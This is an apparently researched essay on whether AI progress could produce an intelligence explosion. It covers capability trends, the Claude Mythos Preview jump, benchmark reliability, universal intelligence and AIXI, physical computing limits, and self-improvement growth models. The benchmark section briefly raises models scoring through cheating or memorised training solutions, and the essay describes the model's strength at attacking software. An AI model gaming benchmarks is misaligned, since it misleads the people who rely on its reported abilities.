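AI Impacts found that a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% over ten years. But on average 14% of the progress in a trend came from such jumps, so a given level of performance had about a one in seven chance of being reached by a jump. The 14% figure is more relevant to the singularity argument, which is about reaching certain levels of ability. It falls within Sempere's range of 8% to 24%.

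This is a reasonable starting point, but it deserves only modest trust, because people usually choose which trends to plot after they know what turned out to be important. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that nobody would have thought of plotting the power of explosives before nuclear weapons, and concluded that we can learn nothing from history about an AI as general as a human. That conclusion is too strong, because the Atlantic records show how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump that people could have predicted.

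Measuring jumps in years also makes them look rarer in fast-moving fields. If a measure of AI doubles every year, an overnight tenfold gain is only about three years' progress, and AI Impacts would not have counted it. A hundred-year jump would require a gain of about 10³⁰ times. For AI, it would be more useful to know how often a field makes a few years' progress at once.

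## Has AI progress over time been smooth?

AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a jump equal to even a few months of progress should stand out from the trend. There has been one clear change of pace, around 2024, and one probable jump, in April 2026.

A model can be ahead of its trend because ability has jumped or because progress has sped up, and nobody can tell which on the day it is released. Suppose an index of ability rises 12 points a year, and a new model lands 6 points above the trend line, half a year early. If later models keep gaining 12 points a year, they will all be half a year early. If they gain 24 points a year, the lead will grow to a year and a half within twelve months.

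### A faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the machine learning test WeirdML. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. Because the test scores only predictions, a complicated curve gets no advantage from fitting the old data more closely.

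On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which write out their working before they answer and first appeared in 2024. The reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

The break may have been less sharp than a fit with two straight lines implies, because several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure. Its cause is also uncertain, because within a few months companies began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more computing power on each answer and train models to write out their reasoning.

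WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and companies have not focused on training models for these conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

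Time horizons now double about twice as fast as they used to. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and in November Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Horizons grow 3.3-fold in a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with the roughly seven hours they would have reached at the older rate.

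The 27-hour figure is less certain than the one-hour figure because it comes from new, harder tasks, and it is expensive to time skilled people on tasks that take days. In the January version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. If the true horizon were half as long, there would have been nearly four doublings since March 2025 instead of nearly five, and the average doubling time would be about five months, which is still less than seven.

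### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at attacking software. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the ECI, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The scores of its best models had followed a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview scored well above that line.

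Anthropic reported the size of the gap in its system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later. Scores had been rising by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, equal to about five months of progress. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month.

Random error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score is imprecise. In June Anthropic gave it 158.9 points, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the April score was equally uncertain, the lead was between about three and nine months. However, the interval only measures how much the score varies when Anthropic leaves out a random fifth of the benchmarks, so it would not reveal a bias in the whole collection. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its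 greatest uncertainty.

The lead shrinks when the comparison includes other companies. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about a month after the announcement, estimates what the model would have scored on the public ECI. It puts Mythos Preview one or two months ahead of the general trend, with a range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead. This may overstate the lead, because the trend uses the dates when other models became generally available, and Mythos Preview had only been announced.

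Earlier Claude models tended to score below OpenAI's on the public index, so a Claude model that caught up would depart further from Anthropic's trend than from the industry's. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, still prefers to compare Claude with Claude, because Mythos Preview should share the weaknesses that held its predecessors back on the index. His comparison is better for learning whether something changed at Anthropic, but the estimate of one or two months is more relevant to whether AI as a whole jumped.

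Mowshowitz attributes the gap to size. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, and Anthropic had worked out how to train such a large model usefully. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, he supports this by pointing out that the smaller model falls on the old line. But the later Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Either Opus 5 is also larger than earlier Opus models, or size was not the only cause.

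### One jump or a lasting acceleration?

Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after three possible turning points. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the turning point. The estimate is a weak basis for predicting future progress because it varies so much with that choice and depends mainly on the newest model's score.

Mythos 5 provided a better test in June. Two months of progress would add about 2.3 points to Mythos Preview's score at the old rate, and about 4.6 at twice that rate. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview. In September, after one more model in the series, Anthropic concluded that the April jump was a one-time event that shifted the trend line upward. But the 95% intervals around these scores are seven to eleven points wide, so the scores can't rule out a faster pace.

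METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside investigation with access to a lot of internal information, came to a different conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026) also interprets the report as evidence of a doubled pace in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Outsiders can't check this estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

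A single jump can account for part of METR's estimate. If Anthropic gained its usual 13.6 points in a year plus a one-off 5.8, the total would be 1.4 times the usual gain, which is near the bottom of METR's range. METR (2026) had also tested an early version of a newer model, Mythos 5.2, and considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

The level of AI ability therefore probably jumped in April, by about five months of progress for Anthropic and one or two months for the industry. The rate of progress rose around 2024. Based on METR's work, it more likely than not rose again at Anthropic, but the public evidence is too imprecise to show by how much.

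### Single benchmarks and real software

Estimates of Mythos Preview's lead vary greatly from one test to another. In the table, the figure for the cyber index comes from Epoch AI, and the others are from *How good is Mythos?*

| Test | Months ahead of trend |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 10 |
| Cyber index (attacking software) | 7 |
| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 1.2 |
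| OSWorld (using a computer) | About 0 |

The largest lead, on SWE-bench Verified, is the least trustworthy. OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 of its 500 problems, so a model should not be able to score much above 84% without luck, cheating or having memorised answers, but Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. Scores had also hardly moved for almost a year, so even a modest rise would have looked like many months of progress. The lead on SWE-bench Pro is doubtful too, because Anthropic's own estimates suggest the model may have seen some of the solutions in training.

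The evidence for a jump in AI's ability to attack software is better. *How good is Mythos?* combined the available tests and put Mythos less than a month ahead of the trend, but some of those tests had used an early version of the model and others were nearly too easy to show a difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) added newer, harder tests and put the lead at seven months, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

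Most of these tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and it is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding new ones. In May, 21 organisations, some of which used the model, recorded 262% more serious flaws than in a typical month of 2025. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much computing power. When the model examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

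### Steady gains that look sudden

In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the best attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps. When success requires completing every step of a long task, a small improvement in reliability can look like a breakthrough. If mistakes are independent, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 96% raises the chance of finishing all 32 from 3% to 27%.

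The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a simpler example. If an AI starts with an IQ of 100 and gains one point a year, it will go from doing none of the tasks that require an IQ of 120 to doing all of them in year 20. Mowshowitz agrees that any steady trend can look sudden in this way, but says the tasks at the threshold are sometimes the ones that matter.

Thresholds explain the completed network attacks well, but they don't explain why Mythos Preview was above the trend on Anthropic's index, which combines tests of many difficulties so that no single threshold has much effect.

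Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much faster than the general trend. This test consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the test launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported that people could solve every environment, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

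Even the rise from 1% to 79% in eight months could have come from steady improvement. If ability grew at a constant rate and scores followed the S-shaped curve used for the ECI, the scores at two-month intervals would be about 1%, 4%, 16%, 46% and 79%. But ability would have to grow very fast. On the first ARC-AGI test, a rise of that size takes about 28 ECI points, or two years at Anthropic's old rate. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 may rise more steeply with ability, and companies may have trained their models for this kind of task, but the general trend alone probably doesn't explain the result.

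Mathematics changed even more abruptly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a year. Counterexamples can be easier to find than general proofs, but they made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

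A threshold probably explains much of this wave. A proof either works or it doesn't, and these problems had stayed unsolved because they were slightly or far beyond the best mathematicians. Once AI passed that level, it could solve a backlog built up over decades. At the same pace, the other 68 problems on this list would run out in about a year. The count shows that AI has reached a very high level in mathematics, but a smooth rise in ability could have produced the wave.

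### Best and worst performance

The same models still make mistakes that most people would avoid. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, based on ones that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

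If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only 86% of the time. But the mistakes were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model performs at its best but not how badly it performs at its worst. A model's best attempts matter most for work like a difficult proof, which needs to succeed only once if someone can check it, but its worst attempts matter more when nobody checks the work. For example, Anthropic described a session in which a user asked Mythos Preview whether a piece of code was needed. The model first answered no, then confidently answered yes, and a quick test showed that the second answer was wrong.

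AI models have also lagged on tasks that require judgement, compared with tasks that have checkable answers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Anthropic's September card, METR found that Mythos 5.1 was markedly better than earlier public models at speeding up the training of a small language model, but still below expert level at open-ended research.

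Progress has therefore been fast but uneven. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But *Humanity's First Exam* tested models at only one point in time, and METR's open-ended tasks are new, so neither yet has a long enough record to show whether the weakest abilities are catching up with the strongest.

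## Is there a highest possible intelligence?

AI models have kept improving so far, but we can't tell from this whether intelligence has an upper limit, because progress towards a distant limit would look the same as progress without one. Another approach is to define intelligence mathematically and check whether it has a maximum under that definition.

### A measure with a maximum

In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is whatever responds to it with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar when it is right. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent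 agent will notice if they are heavily biased and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter turned this definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its intelligence. The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string usually needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

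Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing in the others would score about 0.001. A generalist that earned half the reward in all three would score 0.079. By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a very simple program that remembers which actions have earned rewards.

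The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

Since the weights add up to at most 1, and so does the reward in each environment, no agent can score more than 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined in 2000, gets the highest score. At every step, AIXI considers all the environments that fit what it has observed and gives more weight to the simpler ones. It then works out every future that could follow each action and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Even if one could, the rest of the calculation would take far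 too long.

### From noughts and crosses to the open world

Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that whether a maximum intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how far intelligence can rise before reaching it. In a world that contained only games of noughts and crosses, the best strategy would be easy to learn, and faster computers would play it faster but no better.

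Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to examine every possible continuation to the end of the game. Computers are too slow for this, so chess programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁵ legal positions and Go about 10¹⁷⁰.

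Whether intelligence explodes in a world of chess depends on the scale. Suppose perfect play has intelligence I = 1 and programs improve steadily, reaching 0.5 after half a year, 0.9 after nine-tenths of a year and 1 after a full year. Intelligence doesn't explode on this scale, but it does if we measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), which gives scores of 2, 10 and finally infinity. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, with perfect play at the top, but only the first gives perfect play a finite score.

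Hutter finds the first scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.998. The second scale is also natural for some purposes. It behaves like the time horizon, which would become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes. Hutter also points out that a tiny advantage can be decisive among competing agents, much as a split second can decide a race.

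The real world is far richer than chess, but AIXI still has the highest score in it. Hutter therefore concludes that intelligence has an upper bound in the theory that machines can only approach. He does not know how far below the bound humans are. He doubts that people are already near-optimal at achieving their goals, but says he cannot rule it out. Since humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, he considers it plausible that the series continues well beyond us. Legg and Hutter did not know the human score either, but suggested it might not be very high compared with that of some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses.

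### How much depends on the definition?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and so does Kolmogorov complexity. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore requires a choice of *reference machine*, the computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. This change is negligible relative to very large complexities, but the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a shift of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

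Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how serious this is by constructing reference machines that give a very high weight to a world in which the agent must obey some arbitrary rule or never receive a reward again. An AIXI based on such a machine follows the rule as long as it expects even a modest reward, so it never finds out that the threat is empty. If the rule makes it predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it still obeys, although random guessing would be right half the time.

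This AIXI has almost the lowest possible intelligence when measured with an ordinary reference machine. An agent that does nothing can have almost the highest if the machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure, which Hutter helped invent, is entirely subjective.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and such a strange world would take more than a few bits to describe in any ordinary programming language. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude these machines. A rule could require the reference machine to translate easily into some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine. The exact position of the maximum depends on the choice of reference machine, though large differences, such as the one between a human and a worm, probably do not.

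*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if its starting assumptions are bad. Leike and Hutter discuss a version that overcomes such assumptions in the long run by exploring more, but it has to try actions that it knows are probably very dangerous. It also counts as successful if it falls into an inescapable trap, because every action there is equally good.

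Some critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without some preference among environments, though, an agent's past experience would give it no basis for predicting what comes next. Others might prefer weights based on the problems people actually face, under which a different agent could score highest.

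The measure also ignores how much computation an agent needs. Leike and Hutter prove that programs a computer could run in principle can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes, for example by storing a huge table of AIXI's first moves. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition such a table would hardly be intelligent. The singularity argument needs machines that run on real hardware in a reasonable time, and the upper limit for such machines could be far below AIXI.

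The measure is also hard to use as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can approach the true score only in the limit, so any practical test has to approximate it. The theory gives a clear example of what a highest intelligence could be, but does not measure how far away it is.

### Limits from logic and mathematics

Other results in mathematics seem to limit intelligence, though how much depends on exactly what they rule out. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the AI researcher Toby Walsh's arguments that an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable. These include a possible upper bound on intelligence and the difficulty of some computations.

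The "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet used to argue that every intelligence is specialised, assumes that all possible problems are equally likely. Legg and Hutter reply that it does not apply to their measure, because they weight simple environments more heavily. Part of the difficulty remains, since the results on reference machines show that a good score depends on which environments the test weights most. Even so, the theorem sets no upper limit on success in the real world, for the reason Yudkowsky gave.

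Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. These limits apply to every machine, and to humans too unless the brain does something no computer can. They therefore cannot prove that machine intelligence will stop rising at the human level.

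Limits on what can be proved do affect one theoretical design for self-improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement, so it misses improvements it cannot prove. AI companies rarely prove that a change is an improvement. They test it and keep it if the result seems better, which is less certain but doesn't require a proof.

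Some problems take far too long to solve by checking every possibility. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 towns has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to compare, and adding one more town multiplies that number by 20. But programs routinely find routes through thousands of towns that are within a few per cent of the shortest. Similarly, a computer can beat every human at chess without playing perfectly.

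*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, concludes from such cases that limits from physics, logic and complexity apply to superintelligence but seldom show whether it could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. It would be more useful to know which problems have no good approximate solutions, but there is much less theory about that. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be is to find one and run it.

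Some supposed limits on computation are also only conjectures. According to the same report, AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that certain logic puzzles have no fast general solution. Unless a fast method has been proven impossible, the failure to find one may just reflect how hard people have looked.

### Missing information

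An agent can reason perfectly and still fail because it does not know enough. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note by answering yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player would keep answering yes, but in the thirteenth round doing so gets the player shot. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might survive. More intelligence would not have helped, because nothing in the first twelve rounds gave a warning.

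Chaos limits prediction in a similar way, as in the two-week limit on weather forecasts, but an agent can still prepare for several outcomes.

Experiments can supply missing information, but some take a fixed amount of time. If a project needs one year of thinking and four years of watching how patients respond to a drug, infinitely fast thinking would shorten it only from five years to four. A better thinker might learn as much from one experiment as others do from ten, or replace some experiments with simulations. But Genewein and colleagues point out that computers cannot simulate organisms, economies or the weather precisely enough to replace every experiment.

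They also discuss a possible limit, which they call the *abstraction barrier*, on AI that learns mainly from human writing. A model trained only on texts from before Isaac Newton would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's models might similarly be unable to form concepts that go far beyond the ones people have given them. But humans also needed centuries and many experiments to develop those concepts. If the barrier exists, it limits one way of training AI, and machines that learn by experimenting might get past it.

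### Are humans already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks humans have already reached the highest *kind* of intelligence. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch believes people are universal in a similar way, because they can create and understand any explanation. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that an artificial device could do the work of any part of the brain, or add an ability a particular person lacked. He concluded that humans and artificial minds have "the same range". According to notes for another interview, *David Deutsch & Humanity's Infinite Reach*, this means no future AI will differ from us in kind, however intelligent it is.

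On this view, minds can still differ enormously in speed, memory and what they have learned. Someone with a pencil, unlimited paper and one second for each operation could in principle do everything a computer does. But a current AI chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the person would need about 32 million years to do one second of its work. As *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects, two computers can both be universal without being equally capable.

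A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* goes further and argues that limits on how much a mind can hold also limit what kinds of things it can understand. A truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which neither humans nor AI systems have. A theory might be too big for any human to keep in mind, even if each of its parts is easy. This resembles Cantlon and Piantadosi's explanation of why apes cannot learn certain kinds of reasoning.

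Another commenter, alanf, defends Deutsch by arguing that if people learn to write artificial minds, they can also extend their own memory and speed, so these will not limit what people can understand. That may be true of people with artificial additions, but it implies that an ordinary brain might not be enough. It also leaves open whether the person or the machine does the understanding. Someone who followed a program's steps by hand for years could produce a correct proof without understanding any of it.

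Even if Deutsch is right, his argument does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagines a being that does years of the Manhattan Project's work in one second. Humans might eventually be able to understand everything this being understands, but it would still be as far beyond us in practice as the singularity argument requires.

Deutsch's view also implies a jump. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he expects AI to arrive in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and says that chatbots don't get closer to thinking by getting better at imitating people. AI's recent successes in mathematics count against this, because they came from the same line of language models that began as chatbots. Deutsch could answer that proving theorems within existing mathematics is different from creating a new explanation of the world. Without a test to separate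 the two, it is hard to say whether the jump has happened, is still to come or was never necessary.

### The physics of computing

Physics limits computers more clearly than it limits intelligence. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

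The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a much higher limit in 2000. According to quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc², which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. That is more than 10³⁵ times what a current AI chip does. To reach this limit, the computer would have to convert its entire mass into energy, and Lloyd compared the result to a small piece of the Big Bang.

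The speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can add more computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that growth beyond the solar system can be at most cubic. A sphere expanding at the speed of light has eight times the volume after 200 years that it had after 100, and its volume grows eightfold again by year 400. Exponential growth would eventually exceed this limit, whatever the density of stars.

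### How much room is left?

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates, in effective compute, how much further AI could progress before reaching limits like these. Forethought calls it a rough note, and the estimate leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

The table gives its estimates in orders of magnitude. The growth rates are recent figures from Genewein and colleagues, and the last column shows how long growth could continue at those rates before reaching the estimated limits.

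| Source of growth | Room left | Recent growth per year | Years until used up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 3× | 25 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 1.5× | 34 |
| Chip production with energy from Earth | 5 | 2.5× | 13 |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 14 | 2.5× | 35 |

The rates are only a rough match. For example, the rate for chip technology measures computing power per dollar, while Forethought considers computing power per joule. If AI sped up research, the room for improvement would run out sooner. In total, Forethought finds room for about 23 orders of magnitude of improvement with energy from Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy.

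The estimate for chips uses Landauer's limit, at which a joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Forethought assumes that one arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, so a joule would be enough for 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Current chips manage about 10¹³ operations per joule. The limit is 3 million times higher, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 6. It expects chips of the current kind to gain only about two orders of magnitude.

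Ten erasures is optimistic, because an ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers contains several hundred logic gates, most of which discard information. If an operation erased 300 bits, the limit would be 10¹⁸ operations per joule, and the room for better chips would shrink to five orders of magnitude, which is still large. *Reversible* computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit.

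The software estimate is much less secure. Forethought puts the computation in a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations. It expected GPT-6 to need 10²⁹, assuming that computing power would grow as much again as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If an operation is equally useful to a brain and a model, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need 100,000 times less computing power, a gain of five orders of magnitude. Forethought then adds four to ten more because software could have better training data than people and better algorithms than the brain. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

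This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that operations are equally useful. AI models learn far more facts and languages than any one person, so some of the extra computation goes into extra knowledge. If a model learned as much as a thousand people, the gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to two. The figure for the brain is also uncertain. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ corresponds to about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, but Hutter cites estimates of up to 10¹⁶ a second, which would shrink the gap by another order of magnitude.

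A baby is born with a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while an AI model usually starts training from random numbers. Part of the brain's apparent efficiency therefore comes from an evolutionary search that Forethought does not count. This doesn't prove that the estimate is too high, because engineers who found an equally good starting point could copy it without repeating the search, though finding it might take a lot of resources.

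The four to ten additional orders of magnitude, a range that spans a factor of a million, have the weakest support. They come from another estimate, by Davidson and Houlden, of how much better software could learn than humans do, and nobody has seen a system anywhere near that limit.

For chip production, Forethought's assumptions are extreme. It starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which was 0.1% to 0.3%, and raises it a hundredfold. It then assumes that solar power on Earth multiplies humanity's energy supply by 3,000. The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the new supply would be 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly a third of all the sunlight that hits the planet. Physics might allow this, but people might not accept living under that many solar panels.

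Adding up the orders of magnitude also assumes that all the gains can be achieved in full together. But the best software might need to move data constantly, while the most energy-efficient chips might be good only at simple arithmetic. So Forethought's totals are better evidence that computing is far from its physical limits than of where those limits are.

### Room in computing power and room in intelligence

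A trillion times more effective compute would not necessarily make AI a trillion times more intelligent, or even twice as intelligent. In the earlier example of a scaling law, each tenfold increase in computing power removed 30% of a model's avoidable error. Twelve of these increases, which multiply computing power by a trillion, would remove nearly 99% of the error, but the first three alone would remove about two-thirds. Because prediction error is not a measure of intelligence, the last few increases might bring important new abilities or hardly any.

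How much a system gains from more computing power also depends on its design. Genewein and colleagues report that simple approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but that steady improvement requires very rapidly growing amounts of it. Practical systems do better because their designs build in assumptions about which solutions are worth trying. Those assumptions greatly reduce the search, but they can also exclude the best solutions, and then more computing power no longer helps.

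*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes several ceilings on intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the limits of physics, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm. A system can also lack training data for certain skills, or the first self-improving AI may have flaws that stop its successors early. An intelligence explosion would end at the first ceiling it could not get past. Two explosions with different starting points could end at very different levels.

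Extra computing power can still be useful after individual systems stop improving, because it can run more of them. Genewein and colleagues calculate that effective compute would increase by a factor of 10 billion in ten years at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. Each AI running today could then have more copies than there are people. They therefore think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least when many systems work together. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

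Copies help more with some tasks than with others. A million copies can test a million possible drugs at once, but Hutter sees no clear connection between how many individuals make a decision and how intelligent it is. In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players.

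## Can self-improvement keep going, or does it level off?

Self-improvement can level off far below any physical limit if each round brings a smaller gain than the last. In an example from Chalmers, the first round raises intelligence by 10% and each later gain is half the one before, so a million rounds raise it hardly more than the first six do.

The gains could also shrink more slowly, with the nth gain equal to 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, ...). These gains add up without limit, so the machines eventually pass any given level of ability. But doubling their ability takes about 620 rounds. Improving it a hundredfold takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ rounds, compared with 49 if every gain were 10%. At one round per second, 6 × 10¹⁹ rounds would take nearly two trillion years. For practical purposes this process levels off too, so how quickly the gains shrink matters more than whether they ever stop.

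### The growth equation

Economists usually model self-improvement as continuous, with the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r shows how strongly ability feeds back into speed. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r. The table shows what happens when k is 1 and A starts at 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
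| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same amount of time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before time 2, when A becomes infinite. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before.

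None of these curves levels off. An exponent below 1 only slows growth. With r = 0.5, A still reaches 100, at time 18, compared with 4.6 for r = 1 and 1.8 for r = 1.5. Growth stops only if the equation has a second term that starts small and eventually cancels the first. For example, dA/dt = kA − kA²/M gives growth that looks exponential at first but flattens out at M.

### Why the length of each round matters

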